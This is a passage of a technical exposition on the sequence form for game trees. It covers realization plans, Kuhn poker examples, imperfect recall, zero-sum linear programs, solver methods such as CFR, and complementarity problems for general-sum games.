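The sequence form uses the product of a player's move probabilities as a variable. A sequence is the list of one player's own moves on the path from the root to a node, and ∅ denotes the empty sequence. A realization plan x gives, for each sequence, the product of that player's move probabilities along it, with x(∅) = 1. In the formula above, one number then replaces the row player's move probabilities: the probability of the sequence "check, fold" with the jack.

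Let k, b, f and c stand for check, bet, fold and call. The row player's sequences with the jack are Jk, Jb, Jkf and Jkc, and those with the queen and the king have the same form. The card is not one of the player's moves, but the name includes it to show at which information set the player moves, since checking with a jack and checking with a queen are different moves.

The definition works because, under perfect recall, each information set h has only one sequence σₕ leading to it. If two nodes of h had different sequences, a player who remembered their own moves could tell the nodes apart, so the nodes would not belong to the same information set. Every non-empty sequence therefore consists of σₕ followed by a move c at h, for exactly one h and c, and the number of non-empty sequences is the total number of moves at the player's information sets. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information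 sets with two moves at each, and so has 12 non-empty sequences.

At each information set, the probability of the incoming sequence is divided among the moves:

Σ x(σₕc) = x(σₕ), where the sum runs over the moves c at h.

For the row player in Kuhn poker, x(∅) = 1 and the other equations are:

| Card | At the start | After a check and a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | x(Jk) + x(Jb) = x(∅) | x(Jkf) + x(Jkc) = x(Jk) |
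| Queen | x(Qk) + x(Qb) = x(∅) | x(Qkf) + x(Qkc) = x(Qk) |
| King | x(Kk) + x(Kb) = x(∅) | x(Kkf) + x(Kkc) = x(Kk) |

A realization plan x is not a probability distribution over sequences, so its entries do not add up to 1. For the jack alone, x(Jk) and x(Jb) already add up to 1, and x(Jkf) and x(Jkc) together add another x(Jk) to the total.

In matrix form, the constraints are Ex = e and x ≥ 0. The matrix E has a column for each sequence, one row for the equation x(∅) = 1 and one for each information set. The first entry of the vector e is 1 and the rest are 0. For the row player in Kuhn poker, E is a 7 by 13 matrix. The column player's realization plans y satisfy similar constraints, Fy = f and y ≥ 0. An ordinary mixed strategy is the special case in which the only equation is that the probabilities add up to 1.

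The column player in Kuhn poker moves only once in each play, so ∅ leads to all six information sets. The constraints require six pairs of nonnegative numbers each to add up to 1, so the realization plans form a six-dimensional cube. Its 64 corners are the pure strategies, but 12 inequalities, one for each side, are enough to describe it. Von Stengel notes that in general the corners of the set of realization plans are the pure strategies after merging. The sequence form describes the sides of this set, whose corners the payoff table lists one by one.

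### Converting plans into behavior strategies

To turn a behavior strategy into a realization plan, we multiply the move probabilities along each sequence. The constraints hold because the probabilities at each information set add up to 1.

To go back, we divide. The probability of move c at information set h is

x(σₕc) / x(σₕ).

The constraint for h ensures that these ratios add up to 1. If we multiply them along a sequence, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the entry of x for that sequence. So the vectors x that satisfy Ex = e and x ≥ 0 are exactly those that come from behavior strategies.

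For example, suppose that the row player in Kuhn poker follows these rules:

- With the jack, check with probability 2/3 and always fold after a bet.
- With the queen, check with probability 3/4 and call a bet with probability 2/3.
- With the king, always bet.

The realization plan has the following entries:

| Card | Check | Bet | Check, then fold | Check, then call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
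| Queen | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| King | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the queen, the entry for checking and then calling is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Dividing 1/2 by 3/4 gives back the probability of calling, 2/3.

The row player never checks with the king, so the division after a check is 0/0 and the plan does not determine whether the player would then fold or call. Any probabilities will do, and von Stengel suggests equal ones as an example. The choice cannot affect the result of the game, since all sequences through this information set have probability zero. However, a player who checked with the king by mistake could not use the plan to decide what to do next.

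Such gaps occur only where a player's own earlier moves rule out an information set. If only the opponent's moves or chance rule it out, x(σₕ) is still positive and the plan specifies what to do there.

A pure strategy corresponds to a realization plan whose entries are all 0 or 1. A mixed strategy corresponds to the average of these plans, weighted by the probabilities of the pure strategies. The average satisfies the same linear equations, so it is also a realization plan, and we can convert it into a behavior strategy. Under perfect recall, we can therefore replace any mixed strategy with a behavior strategy without changing the probability of reaching any leaf, whatever the opponent does, as Kuhn proved in 1953.

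The averaging also shows how much of a mixed strategy is redundant. In Kuhn poker, the column player could pick one of the 64 pure strategies uniformly at random, or toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet and call with every card or check and fold with every card. These two mixed strategies are very different lists of 64 probabilities, but both give every non-empty sequence probability 1/2. The opponent cannot exploit the difference because the column player makes only one move per play. A mixed strategy of the column player has 63 free numbers, while a realization plan has only six.

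### The payoff matrices

The sequence form has payoff matrices A and B with a row for each sequence of the row player and a column for each sequence of the column player. For each leaf, we take the two sequences that lead to it and enter the payoff multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on the path. If several leaves have the same pair of sequences, because neither player observed the chance moves, we add their contributions. All other entries are zero.

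In Kuhn poker, the deal in which the row player has the jack and the column player the king gives these entries of A:

| | Kk | Kb | Kf | Kc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jk | −1/6 | | | |
| Jb | | | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| Jkf | | −1/6 | | |
| Jkc | | −1/3 | | |

For instance, if the row player bets and the column player calls, the row player loses $2. The deal has probability 1/6, so the entry is −2/6 = −1/3. The other five deals follow the same pattern, with the sign of each showdown payoff depending on who has the higher card. The matrix is 13 by 13 and has 30 nonzero entries, one for each leaf. The table of pure strategies has 1,728 cells, and each cell is an average over all six deals.

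The expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy, as in a bimatrix game. Play reaches a leaf if chance and both players make the moves on its path. They choose independently, so the probability of reaching the leaf is the product of the chance probability, the row player's entry of x and the column player's entry of y. Multiplying this by the row player's payoff at the leaf and adding over all leaves gives xᵀAy. For a fixed y, this is linear in x, whereas the expected payoff need not be linear in the probabilities of a behavior strategy.

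The small tree from von Stengel's 1999 survey, in which R ends the game and L leads to l or r and then to S or T, shows the complete set of matrices. The row player's sequences are ∅, L, R, LS and LT, and the column player's are ∅, l and r. In this order,

E = [1 0 0 0 0; −1 1 1 0 0; 0 −1 0 1 1] and e = (1, 0, 0),

F = [1 0 0; −1 1 1] and f = (1, 0).

The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

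| | ∅ | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | | | |
| L | | | |
| R | 3, 4 | | |
| LS | | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| LT | | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |

The payoffs after R appear once, in the column for ∅, because the column player has not moved. In the ordinary payoff table they appear twice, once for l and once for r.

Suppose that the row player chooses L with probability 1/2 and then S with probability 2/3, while the column player chooses l with probability 1/3. The realization plans are x = (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and y = (1, 1/3, 2/3). The row player's expected payoff xᵀAy is the sum of

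- 1/2 × 3 = 3/2 from R,
- 1/3 × (0 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3) = 4/3 from LS, and
- 1/6 × (2 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3) = 2/3 from LT,

which is 7/2.

An equilibrium in realization plans is an equilibrium of the original game, but it can rely on choices that a player never has to carry out. In this tree, the row player can choose R while the column player chooses l with probability 2/3 or more. The row player then gets 3 from R and at most 3 from L, so R is a best response. The column player never moves and always gets 4, so no change of strategy would help. Yet the part of the game after L has only one equilibrium of its own, in which the column player chooses l with probability 1/3 and the row player gets 4. A row player who expected that equilibrium after L would choose L instead. The sequence form represents both kinds of equilibrium and does not by itself favor either.

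### Several discoveries of the same idea

The earliest version of the sequence form appeared in a three-page paper from Leningrad, Romanovsky's *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962). "Complete memory" means perfect recall, and the "matricial game" is a matrix game with linear constraints on the players' strategies, a type of game that Abraham Charnes introduced in 1953. Elena Yanovskaya weakened the assumption of perfect recall in 1970. According to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers overlooked Romanovsky's and Yanovskaya's papers for decades.

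Researchers tried to reduce the payoff table instead of replacing it. In 1972, Robert Wilson applied the Lemke-Howson algorithm to game trees but stored only the pure strategies that the players used at each stage, and searched the tree for a new one when the algorithm needed it. Reinhard Selten defined the strategy spaces and payoffs of the sequence form in 1988, but he wanted linear payoffs for a theoretical argument and did not use them for computation.

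Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo published a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum game trees in 1992, without knowing of Romanovsky's result. They used the constraints on sequences for one player but kept the pure strategies of the other. Their linear program therefore has few variables but can have exponentially many inequalities. The ellipsoid method can still solve it in polynomial time, because the method needs only a way to find a violated inequality, which can be done quickly using the tree.

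In *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, von Stengel (1996) used sequences for both players and named the sequence form. Using sequences for both players removes the exponentially long list of inequalities, so an ordinary linear programming solver can handle zero-sum trees, as the next section explains. For general-sum trees, the same matrices lead to a linear complementarity problem.

### What fails when a player forgets

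Some games do not have perfect recall. A team whose members cannot communicate during play acts like one player who keeps forgetting. Poker programs have also used models that deliberately discard details of earlier play to leave room for a more detailed description of the current situation.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a penalty shoot-out with a forgetful shooter. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, then chooses again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. The shot succeeds only if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way.

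Let L and R be the first choices and l and r the second. Two different sequences, L and R, now lead to the shooter's second information set. We could write one equation for each of them:

x(Ll) + x(Lr) = x(L) and x(Rl) + x(Rr) = x(R).

One solution is x(L) = x(R) = 1/2, x(Ll) = x(Rr) = 1/2 and x(Lr) = x(Rl) = 0. The shooter would then have to choose l after L and r after R, which is impossible without remembering the first choice. To rule this out, the probability of l has to be the same after both, so x must also satisfy

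x(Ll) · x(R) = x(Rl) · x(L).

This equation contains products of variables, so the linear description no longer works.

Kuhn's theorem fails as well. With a mixed strategy, the shooter could toss a coin before the game and then choose left twice or right twice. No behavior strategy has the same effect, because its two choices are independent. With mixed strategies of this kind, the shoot-out has an equilibrium, but the shooter would need to remember the coin toss.

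The game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies. Neither player could favor one side in equilibrium, so the only candidate is for both players to choose each side with probability 1/2 every time. The shooter then often miscoordinates and has an expected payoff of 0. Always choosing left would raise this payoff to 1 if the goalkeeper's strategy stayed the same, so the candidate is not an equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but it does not apply to the behavior strategies of a forgetful player.

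Koller and Megiddo's 1992 paper also shows that, without perfect recall, it is NP-hard to decide whether a player can guarantee a given expected payoff. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, show that the problem is NP-hard even with a single player and no chance moves. They start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three conditions, such as "p is true" or "q is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

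Suppose there are m = 2ᵏ clauses. The player first makes 2k choices between left and right, all in the same information set. Since the player cannot remember how many choices have been made, the probability p of going left is the same every time. The choices form k consecutive pairs, and the game ends with payoff 0 if both choices in a pair are the same. Otherwise, "left, right" stands for the digit 0 and "right, left" for 1, and the k digits together select a clause.

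The player then picks values for the three variables in the selected clause and receives 1 if the values satisfy the clause. When setting a variable, the player knows which variable it is but not which clause it comes from, and so must treat it the same way in every clause.

Each clause comes up with probability (p(1 − p))ᵏ, which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4ᵏ = 1/m². With m clauses, the expected payoff is at most m × 1/m² = 1/m. The player can get 1/m only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. An algorithm that decides whether the player can get 1/m therefore also solves 3SAT. With perfect recall, the player would know the clause and could satisfy it.

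Randomization makes this problem hard. The best *pure* strategy in a one-player game without chance moves is easy to find, because each pure strategy leads to a single leaf and checking every leaf is enough. Hansen and colleagues contrast this with zero-sum trees that have perfect recall and chance moves, where finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard but finding the best behavior strategy takes polynomial time. In the sequence form, restricting the player to pure strategies means requiring every entry of x to be 0 or 1, which a linear program cannot express.

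Forgetful players can also need irrational probabilities. Hansen and colleagues describe a one-player game with a single information set in which going left with probability p gives an expected payoff of −2p³ − (1 − p)³. The best choice is p = √2 − 1, about 0.414. A two-player zero-sum tree with perfect recall always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities if its payoffs and chance probabilities are rational, because the constraints and payoffs of its sequence form are linear.

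## Zero-sum game trees: the sequence-form linear program

The sequence form has linear constraints and payoffs, so it can replace the payoff table in the linear program for zero-sum games. In these games B = −A, so a single matrix gives both players' payoffs. The program is easiest to derive for a payoff table, and nearly the same derivation then works for a tree.

### The program for a payoff table

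The column player wants a strategy y that minimizes the row player's best payoff, which means solving min_y max_x xᵀAy. This is not yet a linear program, because it multiplies unknowns by each other and has a maximum inside a minimum.

Suppose first that y is fixed. Then Ay is a constant vector, so the row player's best response solves a linear program: maximize xᵀ(Ay) subject to x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 and x ≥ 0. This program has one equation, so its dual has one variable, u, which is minimized subject to u ≥ (Ay)ᵢ for every row i. Both programs have the same optimal value, the largest entry of Ay.

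This replaces the inner maximum with a minimum. The column player is minimizing too, so a single program can choose u and y together:

minimize u subject to Ay ≤ u1, y₁ + … + yₙ = 1 and y ≥ 0.

The constraints remain linear when y becomes unknown, because u and y are never multiplied by each other.

If the payoffs are positive, one can simplify the program further by dividing y by u, as von Stengel does in lecture slides. The entries of the new vector y′ add up to 1/u, so minimizing u means maximizing their sum, subject to Ay′ ≤ 1 and y′ ≥ 0. These constraints define the polytope Q of the Lemke-Howson algorithm. For the matrix A of the running example, the sums at the nonzero vertices of Q are:

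| Vertex of Q | Strategy | Sum of entries | Row player's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/3 | 3 |
| (2/9, 1/9) | (2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 3 |
| (1/12, 1/6) | (1/3, 2/3) | 1/4 | 4 |
| (0, 1/6) | (0, 1) | 1/6 | 6 |

The largest sum is 1/3, the reciprocal of the value of 3 found earlier. Two vertices and the edge between them reach it, so the column player can put any probability up to 1/3 on column 2. Starting from (0, 0), the simplex method can get to (1/3, 0) in one pivot. It uses only Q, whereas the Lemke-Howson algorithm moves on both polytopes.

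### The program for a tree

For a tree, x and y are realization plans, which satisfy Ex = e and Fy = f, and A is the payoff matrix of the sequence form. If y is fixed, the row player's best response solves

maximize xᵀ(Ay) subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

The dual has one variable for each row of E, so there is one for the equation x(∅) = 1 and one for each of the row player's information sets. If p is the vector of these variables, the dual is

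minimize eᵀp subject to Eᵀp ≥ Ay.

The value eᵀp is an upper bound on the row player's payoff. Any realization plan x satisfies x ≥ 0 and Ex = e, so multiplying the inequality Ay ≤ Eᵀp by xᵀ gives xᵀAy ≤ xᵀEᵀp = eᵀp. By strong duality, xᵀAy = eᵀp for the best x and the best p.

As before, the column player now chooses y and p together:

minimize eᵀp subject to Eᵀp ≥ Ay, Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

This is the sequence-form linear program. Farina derives the corresponding program for the row player, which is to maximize fᵀq subject to Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0. The two programs are duals of each other. Solvers normally return a dual solution along with the primal one, so solving either program gives both players' equilibrium strategies.

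The zero-sum assumption enters when the derivation merges the two minimizations, which is why it does not carry over to general-sum games.

### What the dual variables mean

The matrix inequality Eᵀp ≥ Ay contains one inequality for each of the row player's sequences. For a sequence that ends with move c at information set h, it is

pₕ ≥ (Ay)(σₕc) + Σ pₖ,

where the sum runs over the information sets k that the row player can reach next after that move. The term (Ay)(σₕc) collects the payoffs at leaves where c is the row player's last move. Each payoff is weighted by the probability that chance and the column player make the moves leading to that leaf.

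The variable pₕ therefore stands for the most that the row player can get from h onward, with the same weighting. It must be at least as large as the value of each move at h. Minimizing eᵀp lowers pₕ to the largest of these values, except at information sets that the row player has no reason to reach, where a larger pₕ may leave eᵀp unchanged. The first entry of p, which belongs to the empty sequence, is the row player's best payoff in the whole game. It equals eᵀp because e has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere.

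In Kuhn poker, the column player's equilibrium strategy is as follows:

- With the jack, bet with probability 1/3 after a check, and fold after a bet.
- With the queen, check after a check, and call a bet with probability 1/3.
- With the king, always bet or call.

After checking with the queen and facing a bet, the row player must fold or call. The column player has the jack and bets with probability 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18, and has the king and bets with probability 1/6. Folding loses $1 either way, which contributes −1/18 − 3/18 = −2/9. Calling wins $2 against the jack and loses $2 against the king, which contributes 2/18 − 6/18, also −2/9. So p is −2/9 at this information set. The column player bluffs with the jack just often enough to make the row player indifferent between folding and calling.

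One step earlier, the row player has the queen and must check or bet. If both players check, the opponent has the jack, and the row player wins $1. This happens with probability 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9. Adding the −2/9 from the later decision gives −1/9 for checking. Betting wins $1 against the jack, which folds, and loses $2 against the king, for a total of 1/6 − 2/6 = −1/6. Checking is better, so p is −1/9. The same calculation for the other cards gives:

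| Card | Offer from checking | Offer from betting | p at the start | p after a check and a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Queen | −1/9 | −1/6 | −1/9 | −2/9 |
| King | 7/18 | 7/18 | 7/18 | 1/9 |

The values at the start add up to −1/18, the value of the game, so under optimal play the row player loses an average of about 5.6 cents per hand. Dividing each value by 1/3, the probability of the card, gives the average result with that card: a loss of $1 with the jack, a loss of 33 cents with the queen and a gain of $1.17 with the king.

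To show that the value is −1/18, we also need a strategy that guarantees the row player at least −1/18. One such strategy is to check with every card and, if the column player then bets, to fold the jack, call with the queen with probability 1/3 and always call with the king. This is the case α = 0 of a family of optimal strategies that Kuhn found, one for each α between 0 and 1/3. In this family, the row player bets with the jack with probability α and with the king with probability 3α, always checks with the queen, and then calls a bet with the queen with probability α + 1/3.

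The solution also shows how much each mistake lowers the expected payoff. Always betting with the queen instead of checking lowers it by 1/18. The example plan from the previous section bets with the queen with probability 1/4 and otherwise follows the optimal strategy for α = 1/3, so its expected payoff against the equilibrium strategy above is −1/18 − 1/4 × 1/18 = −5/72.

The linear program does not optimize for winning more than the game's value when the opponent makes a mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen show in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* that its solution may even give back what the opponent has lost. The next section describes refinements that prevent this.

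### Size and worst-case time

The program for Kuhn poker has 20 unknowns (13 entries of y and 7 of p), 13 inequalities and 7 equations, not counting the condition y ≥ 0. With 20 cards instead of three, it has 122 unknowns, 81 inequalities and 41 equations.

The number of unknowns and constraints grows linearly with the number of sequences and information sets, and the payoff matrix has at most one nonzero entry per leaf. The program is therefore at most a constant factor larger than the tree, not counting the extra digits needed to write products of chance probabilities. Solving a linear program takes polynomial time, so finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum tree with perfect recall does too.

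The classical bounds for linear programming are only *weakly* polynomial. As Huiberts explains, the number of arithmetic operations in the ellipsoid method may grow with the number of bits in the data, as well as with the number of variables and constraints. For a game tree, the data are the payoffs and chance probabilities. Two trees of the same shape can therefore have very different worst-case bounds if one has payoffs of 1 and −1 and the other has thousand-digit payoffs.

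### Simplex and interior-point methods

In practice, the choice has long been between the simplex method and interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the inside of the polyhedron.

The simplex method stores the constraint matrix and a factored form of the current basis. Both are usually sparse (nearly all their entries are zero), so memory is rarely the main problem. The number of pivots is less predictable. A common rule of thumb is two or three per constraint, or millions for a program with a million constraints. To bring theory closer to this practical speed, Huiberts (2026) proves better guarantees under assumptions taken from the user manuals of real software, in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*.

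An interior-point method typically takes a few dozen steps, even on very large programs, but each step takes a lot of computation. It solves a system of linear equations whose matrix has the form MDMᵀ, where M is the constraint matrix and D is diagonal. Two constraints produce a nonzero entry in this matrix whenever they share a variable. In poker, each entry of y appears in the inequalities of many different row-player hands, because the row player cannot see the column player's cards. A variable that appears in 1,000 inequalities can produce a million nonzero entries, and factoring the matrix often adds more.

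The methods can also return different equilibria. In Kuhn poker, the simplex method returns an endpoint of the row player's family of optimal strategies, either α = 0 or α = 1/3. An interior-point method returns a strategy between the two unless the solver adds a final step that moves to a vertex. Once the basis is known, a vertex's coordinates can be recovered in exact arithmetic.

### What the results of November 2026 change

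Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming is deterministic and solves the ninth problem on a list of open problems by Stephen Smale, who also proposed the global Newton method.

This algorithm solves a zero-sum tree in a number of arithmetic operations bounded by a polynomial in the size of the tree alone, though payoffs with more digits still make each operation slower. Zero-sum trees already had a polynomial-time algorithm, and the result does not show that the new one is faster than existing software on a poker game. It also does not cover general-sum games, whose equilibria are solutions of a complementarity problem instead of a linear program.

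Kalai also reports a new polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games both players see everything, but chance moves can return play to an earlier position, so one cannot simply work backward from the end as in a finite tree. The sequence form instead handles hidden information in finite trees.

In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether any two vertices of a d-dimensional polyhedron with n facets are connected by a path of at most n − d edges. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but, as Huiberts notes, its longest distance was only about 5 percent above Hirsch's bound. A polynomial bound still seemed possible. OpenAI's polytopes disprove this polynomial Hirsch conjecture, even if a single step may cross a whole low-dimensional face instead of just an edge.

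Before this result, researchers knew bad examples for many particular pivot rules, but a better rule might have avoided such examples. The result shows that no rule can if the simplex method visits only exact vertices.

The result has little bearing on games that a computer could store. Huiberts reports that the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹. The result also concerns the worst polytope, which the polyhedra of poker games need not resemble. The Lemke-Howson algorithm also follows edges, but exponentially long paths were already known for it on games of ordinary size, as a later section explains.

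Methods that leave the edges avoid the obstacle. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time if it slightly perturbs the bounds in the constraints, as practical codes do. Together with the disproof, this proves that perturbation helps. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) gives a polynomial bound on the length of the shortest path when steps may follow any circuit direction. A circuit is a direction that would be an edge direction for some choice of the constants in the constraints, and a step along one can pass through the interior of the polyhedron. The bound does not by itself give a fast way to find the shortest path.

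### Poker as a measure of scale

Poker players and researchers have applied the sequence-form program to games as large as simplified versions of Texas Hold'em. Alex Selby used a variant of the program to analyze one such version. Darse Billings and colleagues used Selby's strategy in their 2003 work, which applied linear programming to several simplified models of the two-player game. Miltersen and Sørensen put the size of each model at roughly ten million positions.

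The full game with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁸ positions, so the models were smaller by a factor of about 100 billion. Billings and colleagues shrank the game by abstraction, grouping hands of similar strength, treating all hands in a group as the same, and not modeling all the betting rounds together. The program solves the model exactly, but its solution is only an approximate strategy for real poker. An opponent who distinguishes between hands in the same group may be able to exploit it.

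Rhode Island Hold'em is small enough to solve without such losses. Each player receives one private card, two shared cards follow one at a time, and there is a round of betting after each deal. The tree has about 3.1 billion nodes. Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved the game in 2005 with a *lossless* abstraction, which merges only situations that are strategically equivalent. For example, before any shared cards appear, the king of hearts is worth exactly as much as the king of spades. The program shrank as follows:

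| Rhode Island Hold'em | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-form program for the full game | 91,224,226 | 91,224,226 |
| After lossless abstraction | 1,237,238 | 1,237,238 |

The smaller program had about 50 million nonzero entries. A commercial interior-point solver took more than a week to solve it and needed 25 gigabytes of memory. Storing the entries with their positions takes only about 0.6 gigabytes, so the solver used about 40 times as much memory as the program itself. The program's size is linear in the size of the tree, but the memory needed to solve it may not be, which limits the approach in practice.

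### Regret minimization

Farina presents learning as the main alternative to linear programming. Two simulated players play the game repeatedly and adjust their strategies after each round. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007.

In each round, CFR works backward through the tree. At each information set, it calculates what every move would contribute against the opponent's current strategy. The calculation is the same as for p, except that later decisions follow the player's current strategy instead of the best move. The regret of a move is its contribution minus that of the current strategy at the information set. CFR adds up each move's regrets over all rounds so far, and in the next round it chooses moves with probabilities proportional to these totals, ignoring negative ones.

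Suppose both players in Kuhn poker begin by choosing every move with probability 1/2. If the row player has the queen and faces a bet after checking, the column player is equally likely to have the jack or the king. Folding contributes −1/6 and calling contributes 0, while the current strategy contributes −1/12. The regret is −1/12 for folding and +1/12 for calling, so in the second round the row player always calls. The column player then has less reason to bluff with the jack, which makes folding more attractive.

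The strategies of single rounds can keep changing like this, but their averages approach an equilibrium. Let x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T be the realization plans in T rounds, let x̄ and ȳ be their averages, and let v be the row player's average payoff. Looking back, the best fixed plan would have given the row player the maximum over x of xᵀAȳ. The row player's average regret R₁ is this maximum minus v. The column player's average regret R₂ is v minus the minimum over y of x̄ᵀAy. Adding the two gives

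R₁ + R₂ = max xᵀAȳ − min x̄ᵀAy.

The right-hand side is the gap between the payoff that ȳ concedes and the payoff that x̄ guarantees. It is zero exactly when (x̄, ȳ) is an equilibrium, so if both average regrets go to zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium, and the gap measures how far they still are from it.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's average regret is at most

(range of payoffs) × (number of information sets) × √(moves per information set) / √T.

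For Kuhn poker, the bound on average regret is 4 × 6 × √2 / √T, which falls to 0.01 only after about 11.5 million rounds. CFR usually needs far fewer, but because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, ten times the accuracy can take a hundred times as many rounds.

CFR's advantage is that it needs little memory. It stores about two numbers for each sequence, one for the total regret and one for the average strategy. It doesn't have to store the payoff matrix, because it can recompute the payoffs from the rules as it goes through the tree, and it never factors a matrix. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant, CFR+, on two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. After merging equivalent suits, the game still had more than 10¹³ information sets, about ten million times the number of rows in the *reduced* Rhode Island program. The computation took 68 days on 4,800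 processor cores. It produced a strategy that loses, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand to even the best possible opponent. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

### First-order methods and sparser programs

CFR uses the payoff matrix only to compute the products Ay and Aᵀx. First-order optimization methods do the same, but adjust the strategies by small steps in the direction that improves each player's payoff. Samid Hoda and colleagues adapted one such method to game trees in 2010. Its worst-case gap after T steps is proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for CFR, although variants of CFR are often faster in experiments.

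The difference between these rates matters most when one wants high accuracy:

| Method | Main use of memory | Extra work for 1,000 times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Constraint matrix and factored basis | None, since the final vertex is exact |
| Interior-point | Constraint matrix and its much larger factorization | About 10 more steps if each step halves the error |
| Hoda and colleagues' method | A few numbers per sequence | 1,000 times as many steps |
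| CFR | About two numbers per sequence | A million times as many rounds, by the worst-case bound |

Two developments have narrowed the gap between linear programming and the low-memory methods. One is the use of first-order methods to solve general linear programs. PDLP, a solver that researchers at Google introduced in 2021, uses the constraint matrix only to multiply vectors and needs no factorization. Methods of this kind can reduce the error by a constant factor each time they restart from an average of earlier points, although the rate depends on the program and can be slow.

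The other development makes the payoff matrix itself sparser. Consider Kuhn poker with k cards, and let y₁, …, yₖ be the probabilities with which the column player checks after a check, from the lowest card to the highest. If the row player checks with card i, the payoff from showdowns after two checks is

(y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ₊₁ − … − yₖ) / (k(k − 1)).

Writing this out for every card takes k(k − 1) matrix entries. Instead, one can add the running totals sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + yⱼ as variables, starting from s₀ = 0. The expression in parentheses is then sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ − sₖ, which has three terms. Each new equation also has at most three, so about 6k entries are enough. For 20 cards, that is at most 120 entries instead of 380.

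The saving is much greater in real poker. Once all five shared cards of Texas Hold'em are on the table, a player can have any of 1,081 two-card hands, each compatible with 990 hands of the opponent. Each way the betting can end therefore adds a block of more than a million entries to the payoff matrix. Programs for CFR avoid processing every entry by sorting the hands and keeping running totals, but an ordinary linear programming solver receives the whole matrix.

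Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm published an algorithm in 2020 that automatically looks for a way to write the payoff matrix in terms of much sparser factors, then passes these to a standard solver. On the last betting rounds of poker hands, they found linear programming competitive with modern variants of CFR, even those written specifically for poker. Linear programming can also return an exact equilibrium.

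## General-sum game trees: Lemke's method and path-following on the sequence form

In a general-sum game tree, the sequence form still replaces an exponentially large table with matrices about as large as the tree. However, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss, so one linear program cannot find both strategies. Lemke's method and the homotopy methods can find them instead.

### From two linear programs to a complementarity problem

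Let x and y be realization plans, and let A and B be the payoff matrices of the sequence form. As in the zero-sum case, the row player's best response to a fixed y solves a linear program whose dual minimizes eᵀp subject to Eᵀp ≥ Ay. The column player's best response to a fixed x solves a linear program with a similar dual, which uses B, F, f and a dual vector q.

The zero-sum program minimizes eᵀp over y and p jointly. If the two players' payoffs were unrelated, its solution would be the y that hurts the row player most, regardless of the column player's own payoff.

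Instead of optimizing, we can write down the conditions under which both players are already at their optimum. By duality, x is a best response exactly when some feasible p gives xᵀAy = eᵀp. Since Ex = e, the right-hand side equals xᵀEᵀp, so the condition becomes xᵀ(Eᵀp − Ay) = 0. With r and s for the slacks, the equilibria are the solutions of

x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, Ex = e, Fy = f,

r = Eᵀp − Ay ≥ 0, s = Fᵀq − Bᵀx ≥ 0,

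xᵀr = 0 and yᵀs = 0.

This is a linear complementarity problem. Each player's sequence has either probability zero or slack zero, where zero slack means that the sequence is part of a best response. The entries of p and q can have any sign and have no complements.

Adding the last two conditions shows what is special about zero-sum games:

xᵀr + yᵀs = eᵀp + fᵀq − xᵀ(A + B)y.

The product of x and y disappears only when B = −A, and then the single linear equation eᵀp + fᵀq = 0 replaces all the complementarity conditions.

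In the small tree from von Stengel's 1999 survey, R ends the game, and L leads to the column player's choice of l or r and then to the row player's choice of S or T. The complementary pairs are:

| Sequence | Probability | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (row player) | x(∅) | p₀ − p₁ |
| L | x(L) | p₁ − p₂ |
| R | x(R) | p₁ − 3y(∅) |
| LS | x(LS) | p₂ − 6y(r) |
| LT | x(LT) | p₂ − 2y(l) − 5y(r) |
| ∅ (column player) | y(∅) | q₀ − q₁ − 4x(R) |
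| l | y(l) | q₁ − x(LS) |
| r | y(r) | q₁ − 2x(LT) |

In one equilibrium, x(R) = 1 and y(l) = 1. Then x(LS) and x(LT) are zero, so q₁ is zero, and both y(r) and its slack are zero. Changing the payoffs cannot remove this tie, because the column player never moves. Game trees therefore produce degenerate problems even with random payoffs. In experiments, von Stengel and colleagues often had to compare many columns of the tableau, and sometimes all of them, before the lexicographic rule settled a tie.

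### Lemke's method without a ray

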